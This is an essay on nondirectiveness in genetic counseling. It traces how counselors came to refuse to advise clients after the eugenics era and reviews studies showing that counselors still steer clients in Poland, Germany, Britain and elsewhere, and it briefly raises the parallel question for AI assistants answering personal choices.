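# Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling as a precedent for AI neutrality on personal choices

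## What does it mean for a genetic counselor to be nondirective?

Genetic counseling is a health service for people who have an inherited condition, or who fear developing one or passing one on. A counselor takes the family history, estimates how likely the condition is to occur or recur, explains what the available tests can show, and talks through the choices that follow. In the United States, genetic counseling is a separate profession. In Germany, Switzerland and Poland, physicians who specialize in genetics provide most of it. *A step forward in genetic counselling* (Tse, Chung and Chu, 2025) compared practice in 15 regions and found the duties broadly the same, with minor differences that it attributed to social and cultural influences.

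For about half a century, genetic counselors have held that they should not tell clients what to decide, a rule they call nondirectiveness. In most of medicine, by contrast, patients expect a doctor to recommend something. Counselors agree much less about what the rule requires them to do.

### Three kinds of meeting

Many genetic counseling sessions follow a prenatal screening result. For example, a pregnant woman's blood test may suggest a raised chance that the fetus has Down syndrome. Screening only estimates that chance, so to learn whether the fetus has the condition she would need a diagnostic test such as amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws off some of the fluid around the fetus and a laboratory examines the cells in it. The counselor explains this difference and goes over the possible results before she decides whether to have the diagnostic test. The World Health Organization's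 *Proposed International Guidelines on Ethical Issues in Medical Genetics and Genetic Services* (1998) recommends stating the risk as a percentage, as a proportion and in words. If the diagnostic test confirms the condition, the guidelines have the counselor set out the alternatives and leave the choice to the couple. The alternatives include raising the child at home, adoption, ending the pregnancy and, for some conditions, treatment before or soon after birth.

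Other clients come before any pregnancy. A couple may learn that both of them carry a recessive condition such as cystic fibrosis, which a child develops only after inheriting an altered copy of the same gene from each parent. The partners are usually healthy, but each pregnancy has a one in four chance of producing an affected child. The couple can accept that risk, test the fetus, create embryos by in vitro fertilization and test them before transfer, use a donor's egg or sperm, or have no children together. *Challenges of Preimplantation Genetic Counselling in the Context of Cystic Fibrosis*, an account of one center's experience with 92 couples, ends by calling for counseling that stays open to discussion instead of applying criteria automatically, and that tells couples about the treatments available after birth.

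People who come for predictive testing are well. Huntington's disease is a progressive, incurable disorder that affects movement, thinking, mood and behavior. The child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the variant that causes it, and anyone who inherits the variant will fall ill if they live long enough. A test can show whether someone has the variant years before symptoms start, but it can't predict exactly when they will start, and the result makes little difference to medical care. Doheny, Dimond and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, observed 21 consultations with 15 people at risk in England and Wales. The clinics held separate appointments, with a break between the discussion and the blood test so that the patient has to come back and ask for the test. All but one of the 15 went ahead, which is unusual because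 many people at risk decide against testing. Some fear the result or worry about its effect on their children, and others would rather not know.

In all these meetings, the counselor knows far more genetics than the client, but the genetics does not settle what the client should do.

### A rule without an agreed definition

From here on, nondirectiveness means that a counselor should not guide a client toward an outcome the counselor prefers, but should help the client reach their own decision. This is close to the geneticist Angus Clarke's definition, which Eichinger, Elger and colleagues (2024) adopt in *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, though they concede that the field has no consensus definition. Few counselors dispute in principle that they should not guide clients this way, but counselors disagree about how much influence the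 rule prohibits and how much help it requires.

Genetic counseling endorsed the term "nondirective" long before examining what it meant. *Nondirectiveness and Genetic Counseling* (Wolff and Jung, 1995) cites a survey in which more than three quarters of medical geneticists, in more than three quarters of the countries surveyed, said they were committed to the principle. Yet of more than 2,500 works on genetic counseling that Wolff and Jung found from 1983 onward, only four took a position on it. The usual explanations were that counselors should be "neutral" and should leave the decision to the client. Wolff and Jung thought both were empty, because people make their own decisions unless physically forced, and "neutral" needs a definition as much as "nondirective" does. They wanted the profession to drop the term.

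The *Code of Ethics* of the American National Society of Genetic Counselors, last revised in 2017, commits members to enabling informed decisions "free of coercion" but does not contain the word "nondirective". German and Swiss law, however, requires geneticists to provide nondirective counseling for prenatal and predictive tests, although their profession has not defined the term.

Practitioners define nondirectiveness in quite different ways. *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* (Chańska and Grunt-Mejer, 2022) reports a survey of 35 clinical geneticists in Poland, nearly a third of the country's total. All but one rated nondirectiveness important or very important. Thirty-one wrote a definition, most with several parts. Twenty-one respondents mentioned giving the patient full and true information, 21 mentioned having no impact on the decision, ten mentioned keeping their own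 opinion to themselves, and only two mentioned supporting the patient.

Chańska and Grunt-Mejer also listed six things a geneticist might do and asked the 35 specialists which were directive. None of the six got a unanimous vote. Thirty said it was directive to tell a patient that she should not end her pregnancy, 27 said the same of answering the question "What would you do?", and 23 of giving an overly optimistic or pessimistic picture of a diagnosis. The sample is small, and Poland is a special case because its abortion law was among the strictest in Europe and a geneticist's certificate could decide whether a woman got an abortion at all. Still, specialists with the same training in one country disagreed about even the plainest examples.

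The 20 geneticists whom Eichinger and colleagues interviewed in Germany and Switzerland differed just as widely. Some said that being nondirective meant presenting the facts in language as value-free as possible and leaving the decision to the family. Others challenged patients to make sure they had thought the decision through, or worked toward a joint conclusion with them. Another group gave their own opinion and then accepted whatever the patient chose. A few thought it acceptable to "steer" parents toward the right decision and considered themselves nondirective as long as they offered a test rather than ordering it.

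### Two readings of the rule

Most of this variety comes down to two readings. On the information-only reading, the counselor gives accurate, balanced facts, states no view and leaves the decision to the client. *Professionals' views on providing personalized recurrence risks for de novo mutations* describes routine practice in roughly these terms: the counselor provides information and avoids offering an opinion or suggesting a particular action. A participant in a Chinese training program, whose words appear in *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, described the ideal consultation as "very objective, no emotions, and no suggestions". (The same participant added that real consultations there are often openly directive, because families of disabled children get so little social support.)

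A decent argument supports the narrow reading. The counselor is an expert on genes and risks, but only the client knows what a disabled child, or ten years of waiting for symptoms, would mean to them. The counselor therefore has no basis for a recommendation. The narrow reading is also definite enough for a trainee to follow.

On the supportive reading, the counselor also questions and challenges the client and helps them reason, without choosing the outcome. The World Health Organization's experts take this view. They say nondirective counseling consists of accurate, full and unbiased information and an understanding, empathic relationship in which the counselor offers guidance and helps people work toward their own decisions. They expressly reject the information-only reading, saying that presenting information and then leaving a family to decide without help is not nondirective counseling.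 They suggest that most people want someone who will listen and help them understand their own values.

In the Huntington's clinics, counselors often gave this help by asking awkward questions. Kate, a patient who was still a minor, said that a bad result would give her even more reason to live her life while she could. The counselor asked whether she couldn't live that way anyway. Kate conceded the point and said she just wanted to know. Doheny and colleagues treat such challenges as an ordinary part of nondirective counseling. That is true on the supportive reading, but the counselor's question would be hard to justify on a strict information-only reading.

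The psychologist Seymour Kessler drew a related contrast between two models of genetic counseling. In the teaching model, the counselor aims to convey information in a way the client can understand. In the counseling model, the counselor aims to help clients find personal meaning in the information and come to terms with what it implies for their future. Roter, Ellington and colleagues (2006) looked for both models in practice in *The Genetic Counseling Video Project (GCVP)*. They recruited 177 American genetic counselors at professional conferences and filmed each one with an actor trained to play a client considering amniocentesis or a test for inherited breast cancer risk. They coded 152 of the sessions statement by statement, then grouped them statistically into four patterns.

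| Pattern | Share of sessions | What the talk was like |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical teaching | 31% | Much clinical information, little about feelings; the counselor does most of the talking |
| Psycho-educational teaching | 27% | Much clinical and psychosocial information, little emotional talk |
| Supportive counseling | 33% | Less information of either kind, much emotional talk and drawing out of the client |
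| Psychosocial counseling | 9% | Little clinical information, much about coping and family; the client talks most |

So teaching was somewhat more common, making up 58 percent of sessions. The simulated clients, who were graduate students and their friends, were more satisfied with the counseling sessions, but they had no decision of their own to make.

Kessler's models overlap with the two readings but differ from them, because the models describe how a counselor spends the session, while nondirectiveness concerns whether the counselor is trying to steer the client toward a particular choice. A counselor can be directive under either model, by teaching with slanted facts or by asking a series of sympathetic questions that all lead to the same answer.

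### Neutrality, withheld facts and silence

A counselor can be value-neutral without being nondirective, or nondirective without being value-neutral, although people often use "nondirective" to mean "neutral". Value neutrality means expressing no judgment about which option is better, and it may be one part of nondirectiveness. A counselor who dwells on the worst cases of a condition expresses no such judgment but still pushes the client hard. By contrast, one of the German geneticists in the study by Eichinger and colleagues would, if parents asked directly, tell them what he or she would probably decide. The geneticist would add that he or she had never been in that situation and that the answer might be wrong for the family. To this geneticist, being nondirective did not mean "locking arms and not telling". Wolff and Jung trace the ban on ever revealing a view to a misreading of Carl Rogers,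 the American psychologist who founded nondirective therapy. They insist that a counselor can speak directly, and even confront a client with an uncomfortable assessment, without trying to manage what the client does.

Withholding information is generally directive, because clients depend on the counselor for the facts and usually cannot tell when some are missing. The World Health Organization's experts object to deliberate slanting for this reason, and 25 of the 35 Polish geneticists counted nondisclosure as directive. The exception is when the client does not want to know. Wolff and Jung suggest that the counselor first offer "information about information", telling the client that there is something to learn about a risk and asking whether they want to hear it, so that a client who goes without the information has chosen to.

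A nondirective counselor still has to talk. According to the World Health Organization, a counselor who answers every hard question with "that's up to you" has provided only half of the service.

### Two senses of autonomy

The two readings rest on different ideas of what makes a decision someone's own. One is autonomy as non-interference, where a choice is mine if nobody pushed me into it. The other treats autonomy as a capacity to understand a choice and reason about it well, which I may need help to do. According to Eichinger and colleagues, the founders of the rule mainly had non-interference in mind. Doheny and colleagues draw on a later formulation, in which freedom from coercion is only part of autonomy and the freedom to make one's own decision depends on a counselor's goodwill.

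The two views can lead to opposite judgments about the same case. Rebecca, a young mother in the Huntington's study, had watched her father decline and had thought about the test for six months. She told the geneticist that she wanted to "get it over and done with". The geneticist found this an odd way to put it, since a bad result would not be the end of the matter, and Rebecca left with a recommendation to return for more counseling before any test. If autonomy means non-interference, the geneticist was interfering with a decision that was already Rebecca's own, but if it means capacity, the geneticist was protecting her autonomy. A counselor who tries to judge how well a client has reasoned can also get it wrong. Doheny and colleagues suggest that Rebecca may have wanted the result for the sake of a family with several health problems, and that the counseling, which concentrated on her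 own state of mind, may have missed this.

### One question, five replies

Suppose a healthy woman whose father has Huntington's disease has heard the basic facts about the test. She asks the counselor, "Should I have the test?"

| The counselor's reply | Information-only reading | Supportive reading |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't answer that. It has to be your decision." | Nondirective, since she already has the facts | Not directive, but no help either |
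| "It will show whether you have the variant, but not when symptoms would start. Some people want to know and many don't." | Nondirective; the model reply | Nondirective but incomplete |
| "Say the result is bad. What would the next month be like, and would you still be glad you knew?" | Doubtful; the question may put her off | Nondirective; the model reply |
| "In your place I would probably have it, but I have never been in your place." | Directive | Disputed |
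| "Yes, I think you should." | Directive | Directive |

The readings agree that a flat recommendation is directive, though nine of the 35 Polish geneticists did not count telling a patient to take a test as directive. The readings disagree about whether a counselor who stops at refusing to advise or giving the bare facts has done the job, but not about whether those responses are directive.

Even people who favor support disagree about whether counselors should share their own view when a client asks. Doing so still leaves the decision to the client. One geneticist in the German and Swiss interviews volunteered an opinion immediately, reasoning that most parents would infer one anyway and could at least put a stated opinion in context. But a worried client may hear "I would probably have it" as advice, whatever caveat follows. Among supporters of the broad reading, only those who also insist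 on value neutrality will consider this reply directive.

A searching question about a bad result can steer a patient, depending on when the counselor asks it. A Swiss geneticist told Eichinger and colleagues, "when the people, they say no, I challenge them". In the British Huntington's clinics, most of the people challenged wanted to say yes, as did nearly everyone in that sample. Steering is any influence that makes one option more likely, whether or not anyone intends it, so a counselor who challenges only one answer steers people toward the other. To stay nondirective on the supportive reading, the counselor would have to question this woman just as closely if she had said that she did not want to know.

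People now bring questions like hers to AI assistants. The companies that build these assistants write rules for their replies, and they have to decide whether an assistant should give only the facts, help the person think, or offer an opinion when asked.

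## Why did genetic counselors adopt the rule after eugenics?

Moral revulsion at eugenics explains a good deal about why genetic counselors adopted the rule, but it doesn't fit the dates well. Before the Second World War, geneticists used their science to support laws about who could have children, and Nazi Germany took similar ideas as far as mass murder. In the usual account, this appalled geneticists, and those who counseled families resolved never to tell anyone what to do about having children. But American geneticists stopped giving advice while some of their leaders still hoped for a eugenic result, and German geneticists, who had the most reason to be appalled, adopted the rule some twenty years after the Americans.

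### Heredity clinics and their money

The eugenics movement sought to improve a population's heredity by controlling who had children. The British scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. In the United States the movement centered on the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, where the geneticist Charles Davenport's staff collected family trees to separate "good" families from those they thought prone to low intelligence, poverty or drink. The office campaigned for compulsory sterilization. According to Pan, Schuette and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Genetic Counseling*, more than 30 states passed sterilization laws, and officials used them to sterilize more than 60,000 people. Eugenics had support across the political spectrum, including from many progressives who expected it to reduce poverty and crime.

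Davenport gave marriage advice to couples who asked him about heredity. In the early 1940s, universities began to offer this kind of advice in heredity clinics. The University of Michigan opened one in 1940, the University of Minnesota opened the Dight Institute in 1941, and the Bowman Gray School of Medicine in North Carolina started a program at about the same time.

Eugenicists paid for much of this. Charles Dight, a physician and socialist who admired Hitler's eugenic program, spent years campaigning to sterilize Minnesota's "feeble-minded". Stillwell (2013), in *Interpreting the Genetic Revolution*, recounts that he left the university about $75,000 on condition that the new institute "promote biological race betterment". The institute also took over 45,000 folders of family records from the Eugenics Record Office. Turner (2012), in *Will My Baby Be Normal?*, reports that the other two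 clinics both accepted about $100,000 from Wickliffe Draper, a millionaire who admired the Nazis. The Michigan geneticists worried that Draper would push them toward research on racial differences. In North Carolina, C. Nash Herndon agreed without evident qualms to Draper's terms that the clinic not advocate interracial marriage and that it accept sterilization as a treatment.

### Sheldon Reed and the refusal to advise

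The biologist Sheldon Reed took over the Dight Institute in 1947 and coined the term "genetic counseling" that year. Geneticists in Europe called this work "genetic hygiene". Reed publicly objected that Americans associated hygiene with soap and toothpaste, but he told a colleague that the phrase was "eugenically tainted". Paul's *From Eugenics to Medical Genetics* (1997) traces his description of counseling as "a kind of genetic social work without eugenic connotations" to reflections he wrote more than 25 years later. Historians often quote the description as if he had written it in 1947, but it is better evidence of how he saw the work in the 1970s than in 1947.

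For almost a decade, Reed's *Counseling in Medical Genetics* (1955) was the only book on the subject. Parents often asked him directly whether they should have more children, and he wrote that counselors did not answer this question "because we cannot". He reasoned that the counselor had not felt the emotional force of the family's problem and did not know their circumstances well. The counselor could explain the genetics thoroughly, but the husband and wife had to decide alone. This argument rests on the counselor's ignorance and is close to the case for reading nondirectiveness as giving information only. But Reed also expected counselors to have deep respect for clients' feelings.

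Turner quotes a reply from the institute that shows what clients could expect. An obstetrician had written on behalf of a couple with an albino child. The counselor answered that "this unhappy couple" had exactly one chance in four of having another albino child and made no recommendation. Counselors could offer little else, because they had no prenatal test for such conditions and a couple could avoid the risk only by having no more children of their own.

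Reed was more willing to give advice on other questions. Adoption agencies regularly asked him to assess mixed-race babies, and he advised on whether to place them with white families. He described the advantages of sending disabled children to institutions. He also supported Minnesota's nominally voluntary sterilization law, which the state used on people in its institutions until the 1960s. His refusal to advise therefore applied mainly to whether a couple of sound mind should have another child. The people eugenicists had been most eager to control benefited much less from it.

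### What counselors expected couples to choose

Reed also expected these couples to make what he considered good choices. In the 1950s he wrote that people of normal mentality would behave in the way that seemed correct to society. From this he derived the principle that "the mentally sound will voluntarily carry out a eugenics program" if they can get genetic counseling. Pan and colleagues quote this alongside his statement that the decision belonged to the husband and wife alone.

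Other geneticists thought as Reed did. Lee Dice, the first director of the Michigan clinic, thought anyone who understood the risk of having a "defective" child and still had children would be "an abnormal person indeed." Hermann Muller, a Nobel laureate, warned in his 1949 presidential address to the American Society of Human Genetics that modern medicine was keeping carriers of harmful genes alive to pass them on. Geneticists who shared this fear but had ruled out coercion needed some other way for the population to improve. Turner describes their solution as faith that couples who knew the facts would decide as a geneticist would.

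So these counselors saw no conflict between declining to advise and hoping for a eugenic outcome, and the rule was easy to follow as long as they expected to like the result. The hope lasted a long time. Pan and colleagues report that nearly every study of the effectiveness of genetic counseling from the 1960s to the 1990s looked at its impact on disability and reproduction. Those would be odd measures of success if the aim were only to help people reach their own decisions.

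Turner points out that, unlike old-style eugenicists, these counselors widely rejected coercion, the ranking of races and the idea that all sorts of behavior were hereditary. Reed lectured that any eugenic program had to serve the individual first and would fail if a government forced it on people. According to Paul, Reed never denied that he and his colleagues cared about improving the population, but he insisted that counseling had a different purpose.

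Still, the clean break with eugenics is a myth. Robert Resta, the genetic counselor who wrote the historical chapter in Pan and colleagues' textbook, disputes it in The DNA Exchange's *My Generation Is More Ethical Than Your Generation*, noting that Reed joined the American Eugenics Society in 1956 and remained a member for nearly two decades. Houtz and Mueller (2025), in *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education*, describe postwar eugenicists generally as turning from state control to private, individual choice. After the war, leading geneticists came to accept that individuals should decide for themselves, but were slower to change their views about what those individuals ought to choose.

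### What came from Carl Rogers

The word "nondirective" came from psychotherapy. In *Counseling and Psychotherapy* (1942), Carl Rogers proposed that a therapist should listen, put the client's feelings into words and let the client work the problem out, without diagnosing it, prescribing a solution or choosing the goals of treatment. He based this on his belief that people can solve their own problems and do so best with someone who accepts them. He later preferred the term "client-centered", which emphasized the therapist's empathy and acceptance instead of what the therapist avoided doing.

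Geneticists borrowed the name and the ban on advice from Rogers, but much less of his method. Stillwell finds Rogers's principles in Reed's counseling, but the reason Reed gave in 1955 for not advising a family was that he did not know enough about their life, rather than a theory of how people solve problems. The settings also differed, because a client in therapy already knows most of what matters about the problem, while a couple asking about recurrence risks needs information from the counselor. Wolff and Jung found no sign that geneticists had noticed the later development of client-centered therapy. They suggested several possible causes, including the field's poorly defined goals and a latent defensiveness among geneticists. Without the rest of Rogers's method, "nondirective" could easily come to mean giving the facts and saying nothing more.

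### A profession from outside genetics

New tests soon made the decisions harder. In 1966 researchers used amniocentesis to examine a fetus's chromosomes, and in 1968 Henry Nadler reported the first prenatal diagnosis of Down syndrome. After *Roe v. Wade* (1973) established a right to abortion, women in every state could legally end a pregnancy after such a diagnosis. Reed's couples had been deciding whether to conceive again, but a counselor in the 1970s might be talking to a woman who was already pregnant and had to decide soon whether to continue. The tests took a long time to explain and did not always give a clear answer.

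The first program to train genetic counselors opened in 1969 at Sarah Lawrence, a liberal arts college with no medical school and no medical geneticists on its faculty, and graduated its first class in 1972. Melissa Richter, who had a doctorate in psychology, said she had the idea after reading Reed's book. Paul stresses that the founders had not been among the leading figures in human genetics. Joan Marks, a psychiatric social worker, became director in 1974 and gave psychology a large place in the training, so her students learned some of the therapeutic skill that geneticists had left out when they borrowed the word "nondirective" from Rogers.

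Most of the first graduates were women, and Resta describes them as well educated, politically liberal and sympathetic to the feminism of the time. They supported abortion rights and distrusted male authority in medicine. Many would have had principled reasons not to direct a woman's decision about her pregnancy, whether or not they expected her to choose as geneticists hoped.

But the new counselors did not write the field's first formal definition. A committee of the American Society of Human Genetics drafted it, with no master's-level counselor among its members, and the society adopted it in 1975. It defines genetic counseling as a "communication process" in which a trained person helps an individual or family to do five things:

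- understand the medical facts
- appreciate how heredity contributes to the disorder and to the risk for relatives
- understand the options for dealing with that risk
- choose the course of action that seems right to them, given their view of the risk, their family goals and their ethical and religious standards, and act on it
- adjust as well as possible to the disorder or the risk

The definition does not use the word "nondirective," but its fourth item contains the substance of the rule. The definition is closer to the supportive reading than to the information-only one, because the counselor is to help with both the choice and the adjustment afterward. Counselors formed their own organization, the National Society of Genetic Counselors, in 1979, and a year later it had only about 200 members.

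### How far the rule spread

Eichinger and colleagues say the rule was established by the end of the 1960s in the United States and in the 1980s internationally. Much of the evidence for its spread comes from the social scientist Dorothy Wertz and the ethicist John Fletcher, who surveyed 682 geneticists in 19 countries in 1985 and 1986. According to Chańska's summary of their findings in *The principle of nondirectiveness in genetic counseling* (2022), clinical geneticists in many countries had accepted the principle by then.

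Wertz and Fletcher ran a much larger survey in the mid-1990s, with 2,906 respondents in 36 countries and a response rate of 63 percent. It asked what they would do if a fetus had a particular condition, such as Down syndrome, severe open spina bifida or the variant for Huntington's disease. The options were to counsel without bias, slant the information pessimistically or urge the woman to end the pregnancy. A large majority in Canada chose unbiased counseling, but almost nobody in China did. In most countries outside the English-speaking world and parts of Western Europe, most geneticists said they would deliberately slant what they told the client. Wertz and Fletcher (2004), in *Counseling*, therefore describe nondirectiveness as the preferred approach in the United States, Canada, Britain and other countries influenced by English and American medicine. Geneticists elsewhere had accepted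 it in principle more than they followed it in practice.

Abortion politics explains this map better than revulsion at eugenics does, since the revulsion was not confined to English-speaking countries. In the mid-1990s survey, counselors were most willing to be directive in countries where the public largely agreed about abortion, whether most people accepted it or rejected it, and least willing where the public was divided. A counselor who urges women to have abortions, or not to have them, runs a professional risk in a divided country but very little where nearly everyone agrees. The pattern is only a correlation, though, and self-protection is not the only way to read it. A counselor in a divided country also has better reason to think that the next client's values may differ from the counselor's own.

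### Which causes fit the dates?

Chańska lists several causes historians have proposed besides the reaction to Nazi crimes and forced sterilization. Patients demanded more say in their treatment, and women won more control over reproduction. The first specialists in genetics came from a scientific culture of supplying facts without making recommendations. Genetic counseling then became a separate profession made up almost entirely of women, who were less inclined than their male colleagues to tell patients what to do.

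These causes belong to different decades. Reed was already refusing to advise couples in 1955, before the movements for patients' and women's rights had changed medicine and well before Sarah Lawrence trained any counselors. Scientists' habits better explain that early period. Reed had a doctorate in biology and Dice had trained as a zoologist, so neither had spent years telling patients what treatment to have. The social movements explain why a custom of a few clinics became a professional principle around 1970. The makeup of the profession probably helped that principle last. By the 1990s, 93 percent of master's-level counselors in the United States were women, compared with 45 percent of physicians in genetics. But this makeup can't explain the 1975 definition, which members of the older professions wrote.

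Genetic counselors feared accusations of coercion throughout this period. Wertz and Fletcher write that the founders wanted to avoid such accusations by distinguishing genetic counseling from earlier, more directive practice. In the 1970s, Reed said he thought that keeping counseling separate from eugenics had helped it grow quickly, and that people would probably have rejected it if he had presented it as a eugenic technique. Reed, himself a founder, therefore saw that the rule was useful to the field, though he could also have sincerely believed in it.

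Whatever their motives, counselors gave up some control by declining to advise. Turner argues that they were so wary of looking like eugenicists that their clients had an outsized influence on how the field developed. The parents who came to the clinics wanted a healthy child and wanted to know the odds of having one, and they showed little interest in the gene pool.

### Germany from 1970 to 2010

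West German geneticists were late to adopt nondirectiveness, as *Nicht-Direktivität als Leitkategorie in der humangenetischen Beratung in zeithistorischer Betrachtung* (Söhner, Rolfes et al., 2022) shows from professional documents and interviews. If horror at Nazi eugenics had been enough to produce the rule, they should have been among the first to adopt it.

In 1968 Walter Fuhrmann and Friedrich Vogel published an openly directive guide to genetic family counseling. They argued that a physician takes responsibility for the patient, influences the patient's decision and shares responsibility for it. A year later, specialists met in Marburg for a conference on genetics and society. Its theme was the hereditary health and productive capacity of future generations. They discussed a plan for a counseling center, which opened for northern Hesse in 1972. The federal government was in favor, and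 its 1970 health report called for more attention to human genetics in sex education, family planning and marriage counseling. Critics thought state-supported medical paternalism could lead to a new eugenics.

Söhner and colleagues date the turn to nondirective counseling to around 1990. Of the 29 geneticists whose interviews they analyzed, seven used the word "nondirective" and more than half touched on the idea. One recalled that counseling was still strongly eugenic well into the 1980s and included advice on whether to have children. The same geneticist remembered fighting desperately to stay nondirective when clients asked what the doctor would do, and telling them that it was their family and their life, and they had to decide. Several interviewees credited Helmut Baitsch, a geneticist who helped found a research program on psychotherapy at Ulm in 1980. The program led many medical schools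 to have students practice counseling through role play.

The professional guidelines changed in the same direction. The 1996, 2007 and 2011 versions all called for nondirective counseling, but only the 2011 version explicitly mentioned the client's autonomy. Gerhard Wolff and Christine Jung, the most influential German writers on the subject, disliked the term "nondirective". In their 1996 training plan, they proposed replacing it with "experience-oriented" because they thought it suggested that a counselor could avoid having any influence. The boards of the two German genetics associations recommended the plan, but the profession kept the old term.

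The interviews are weaker evidence than the documents. All the interviewees had taught at universities, and they were looking back from a time when everyone approved of the rule. Söhner and colleagues warn that some may have been repeating the guidelines instead of remembering what they thought at the time. A few said that nondirectiveness was already the standard in the 1980s. But the 1968 guide doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it dates from more than twenty years after the war.

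Eugenics still mattered in the German case, because critics kept the memory of it alive and geneticists who wanted to run counseling centers had to answer them. Geneticists also changed along with the rest of medicine. They accepted the moral lesson after outside critics had pressed it and doctors in most fields had begun to give up paternalism and give more weight to patients' own decisions.

### The reasons for the rule, and whom they serve

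This history mixes together three reasons for the rule. The usual one is to limit the power of governments and professionals over reproduction. That limit protects clients from pressure to be sterilized or to end or continue a pregnancy. It also protects people who never see a counselor, such as members of groups whose numbers eugenicists wanted to reduce. This reason rests on autonomy as non-interference and requires only restraint, so a counselor could satisfy it by handing over a leaflet.

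Respect for clients' differing values is the reason most directly concerned with the client's benefit. People differ in religion, in the families they want and in how much risk they can live with, so a decision that suits one couple could be wrong for another with the same test result. Reed's admission that he did not know his clients' lives reflects this respect, as does the clause in the 1975 definition about the family's own goals and standards. Respecting a client's values can require more than restraint, because a client who has not yet worked out what matters to her may need help to do so.

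Protecting the profession mainly benefits the counselor. A counselor who never recommends anything is harder to accuse of eugenics, stays out of the fight over abortion, and gets less of the blame if the client regrets her choice. Fuhrmann and Vogel's directive physician at least accepted a share of the responsibility. The client benefits only indirectly, from a service that people trust enough to use. Protecting the profession also favors the information-only reading of nondirectiveness, since declining to answer a hard question is the safest response for the counselor. When a doctor tells a couple that it is their life and their decision, they can't tell from those words whether the doctor is respecting their values or avoiding blame.

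## Do counselors who aim at neutrality still steer their clients?

Many counselors do, at least some of the time. Recordings of genetic counseling sessions include advice and judgments even from counselors who believe in nondirectiveness. The steering is often mild, and its direction depends on the country, the condition and the counselor. Researchers know much less about whether it changes what clients decide.

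Some of the evidence comes from counselors' own reports. These probably overstate how nondirective counselors are, since almost all counselors approve of nondirectiveness. Wolff and Jung cite Carl Rogers's 1942 remark that all counselors tend to consider themselves nondirective. Recordings are better evidence, but by 2008 only 18 studies had taped genetic counseling sessions and analyzed the conversations.

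### Counting directive remarks

In *Nondirectiveness in Genetic Counselling: An Empirical Study* (1997), Susan Michie and colleagues tried to measure directiveness using transcripts of 131 consultations with 11 counselors. They counted three kinds of remark about clients' actions, thoughts or feelings as directive: advice, expressed views and selective encouragement. They also asked the counselors and clients how directive the sessions had been.

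| Category | What the counselor does | Invented example | Mean per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Tells the client what to do | "Talk to your sister before you have the test." | 5.8 |
| Evaluation | Judges something, for instance as good or bad | "That's really quite a low risk." | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement | Encourages or discourages something the client has said, felt or done | "You're right to want to know." | 1.7 |

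The average consultation therefore contained about 13 directive remarks. According to Hinde, who covered the study for *Times Higher Education*, none of the 11 counselors rated their own style as "not at all" directive. Half of the clients who had a decision to make felt that the counselor had steered them.

The 13 directive remarks include advice about procedure as well as advice about the decision, so not all of them were attempts to change a client's mind. Telling a client to bring her aunt's medical records next time counts the same as telling her not to risk another pregnancy. The averages also don't show how the remarks were spread across sessions, and a few very directive sessions could account for many of them. The clients' answers are better evidence of steering than the count, although clients can miss deliberate steering or feel steered when nobody intended it.

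Counselors were most likely to offer solutions to clients of low socioeconomic status. Perhaps they assumed these clients wanted to be told what to do, or these clients asked for advice more often. Either way, poorer clients got less of the neutrality the profession had promised, and poor families had been among the main targets of the eugenics movement.

Michie's team found no correlation between how directive a session was and how satisfied the client was. A spokesman for the team added that even clients who knew their counselor had an opinion did not feel that it put pressure on their decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the half who felt steered, unless clients distinguish between noticing a counselor's opinion and feeling obliged to follow it. Satisfaction is also a weak test of nondirectiveness, because a counselor may push a client skillfully and still leave them satisfied. The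 spokesman called absolute nondirectiveness "probably impossible and possibly undesirable".

### What counselors admit to

Dianne Bartels and colleagues surveyed practitioners in the same year. Chańska and Grunt-Mejer, who cite the survey in their work on Poland, report that counselors endorsed nondirectiveness but did not always apply it, and sometimes knew they were being directive. So some of the steering is deliberate. Some is probably also hard to avoid, since several German and Swiss geneticists told Eichinger and colleagues that it was difficult to present options neutrally when they held a strong opinion.

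Geneticists in different countries depart from the rule in different directions, so the medical facts alone don't explain these departures. Marteau, Drake and colleagues (1994), in *Counselling following diagnosis of fetal abnormality*, compared what geneticists in Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom said about counseling women at risk of having a child with one of a range of conditions. Geneticists in all three countries described a largely nondirective style, but the Germans and the Portuguese were significantly more directive than the British. German geneticists were more likely to encourage a woman to continue an affected pregnancy, and Portuguese geneticists were more likely to encourage her to end it.

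The geneticists' approach also varied with the condition. Marteau and colleagues found no condition on which at least 70 percent of the geneticists in each country took the same approach. A woman's chance of being encouraged to end or continue her pregnancy therefore depended on which doctor she saw as well as on where she lived. Another comparison, which Chańska and Grunt-Mejer cite, found a similar split within Germany, where counselors in the formerly communist east were more directive and more accepting of abortion than those in the west.

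These findings are all self-reported, and self-report bias may differ between countries. The rule of nondirectiveness was especially well established in Britain, so British geneticists may have had the most reason to describe themselves as nondirective. Some of the gap between them and the others could be a difference in candor. The opposite leanings of the Germans and the Portuguese are harder to explain this way, because both groups were admitting to something their profession disapproved of.

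### Exceptions and refusals in Poland

In 2016, 22 of 35 Polish geneticists told Chańska and Grunt-Mejer that a geneticist should sometimes be directive, although nearly all of the 35 endorsed nondirectiveness. Only 13 treated the rule as absolute.

When asked for examples, 14 geneticists mentioned decisions that could turn out badly, such as those that would damage the patient's health or harm her relatives. Four of these meant preventive treatment or early testing, which a doctor in any other field would readily recommend. Eight mentioned what the researchers classed as irresponsible decisions about having children. These included pregnancies that would endanger the mother, but also "irrational" decisions and, in one answer, a woman's wish to end a pregnancy because of a mild defect. Five mentioned patients who could not decide for themselves. An exception for irrational decisions is much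 wider than one for preventive treatment, because the geneticist decides what counts as irrational.

Polish geneticists could also influence the outcome without expressing an opinion. A woman who wanted an invasive test such as amniocentesis needed a referral and had to see a geneticist first. Nearly all of the 35 thought a worrying scan or screening result justified a referral. About half would refer her for extreme anxiety alone, and only eight would do so on her request alone.

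Nine of the geneticists also said that women who rule out abortion should not have invasive tests. These tests carry some risk of miscarriage, and presumably the nine thought it was not worth taking if the result would change nothing. But the questionnaire later described a 42-year-old pregnant woman whose first child had Down syndrome. She wanted to know whether the second would have it too, although she would continue the pregnancy regardless. Only one geneticist would have refused her. Of the eight who had objected in principle and also answered this question, seven changed their minds. So geneticists' general statements are an unreliable guide to what they would do, and here they made the geneticists look stricter than they were when considering a particular patient.

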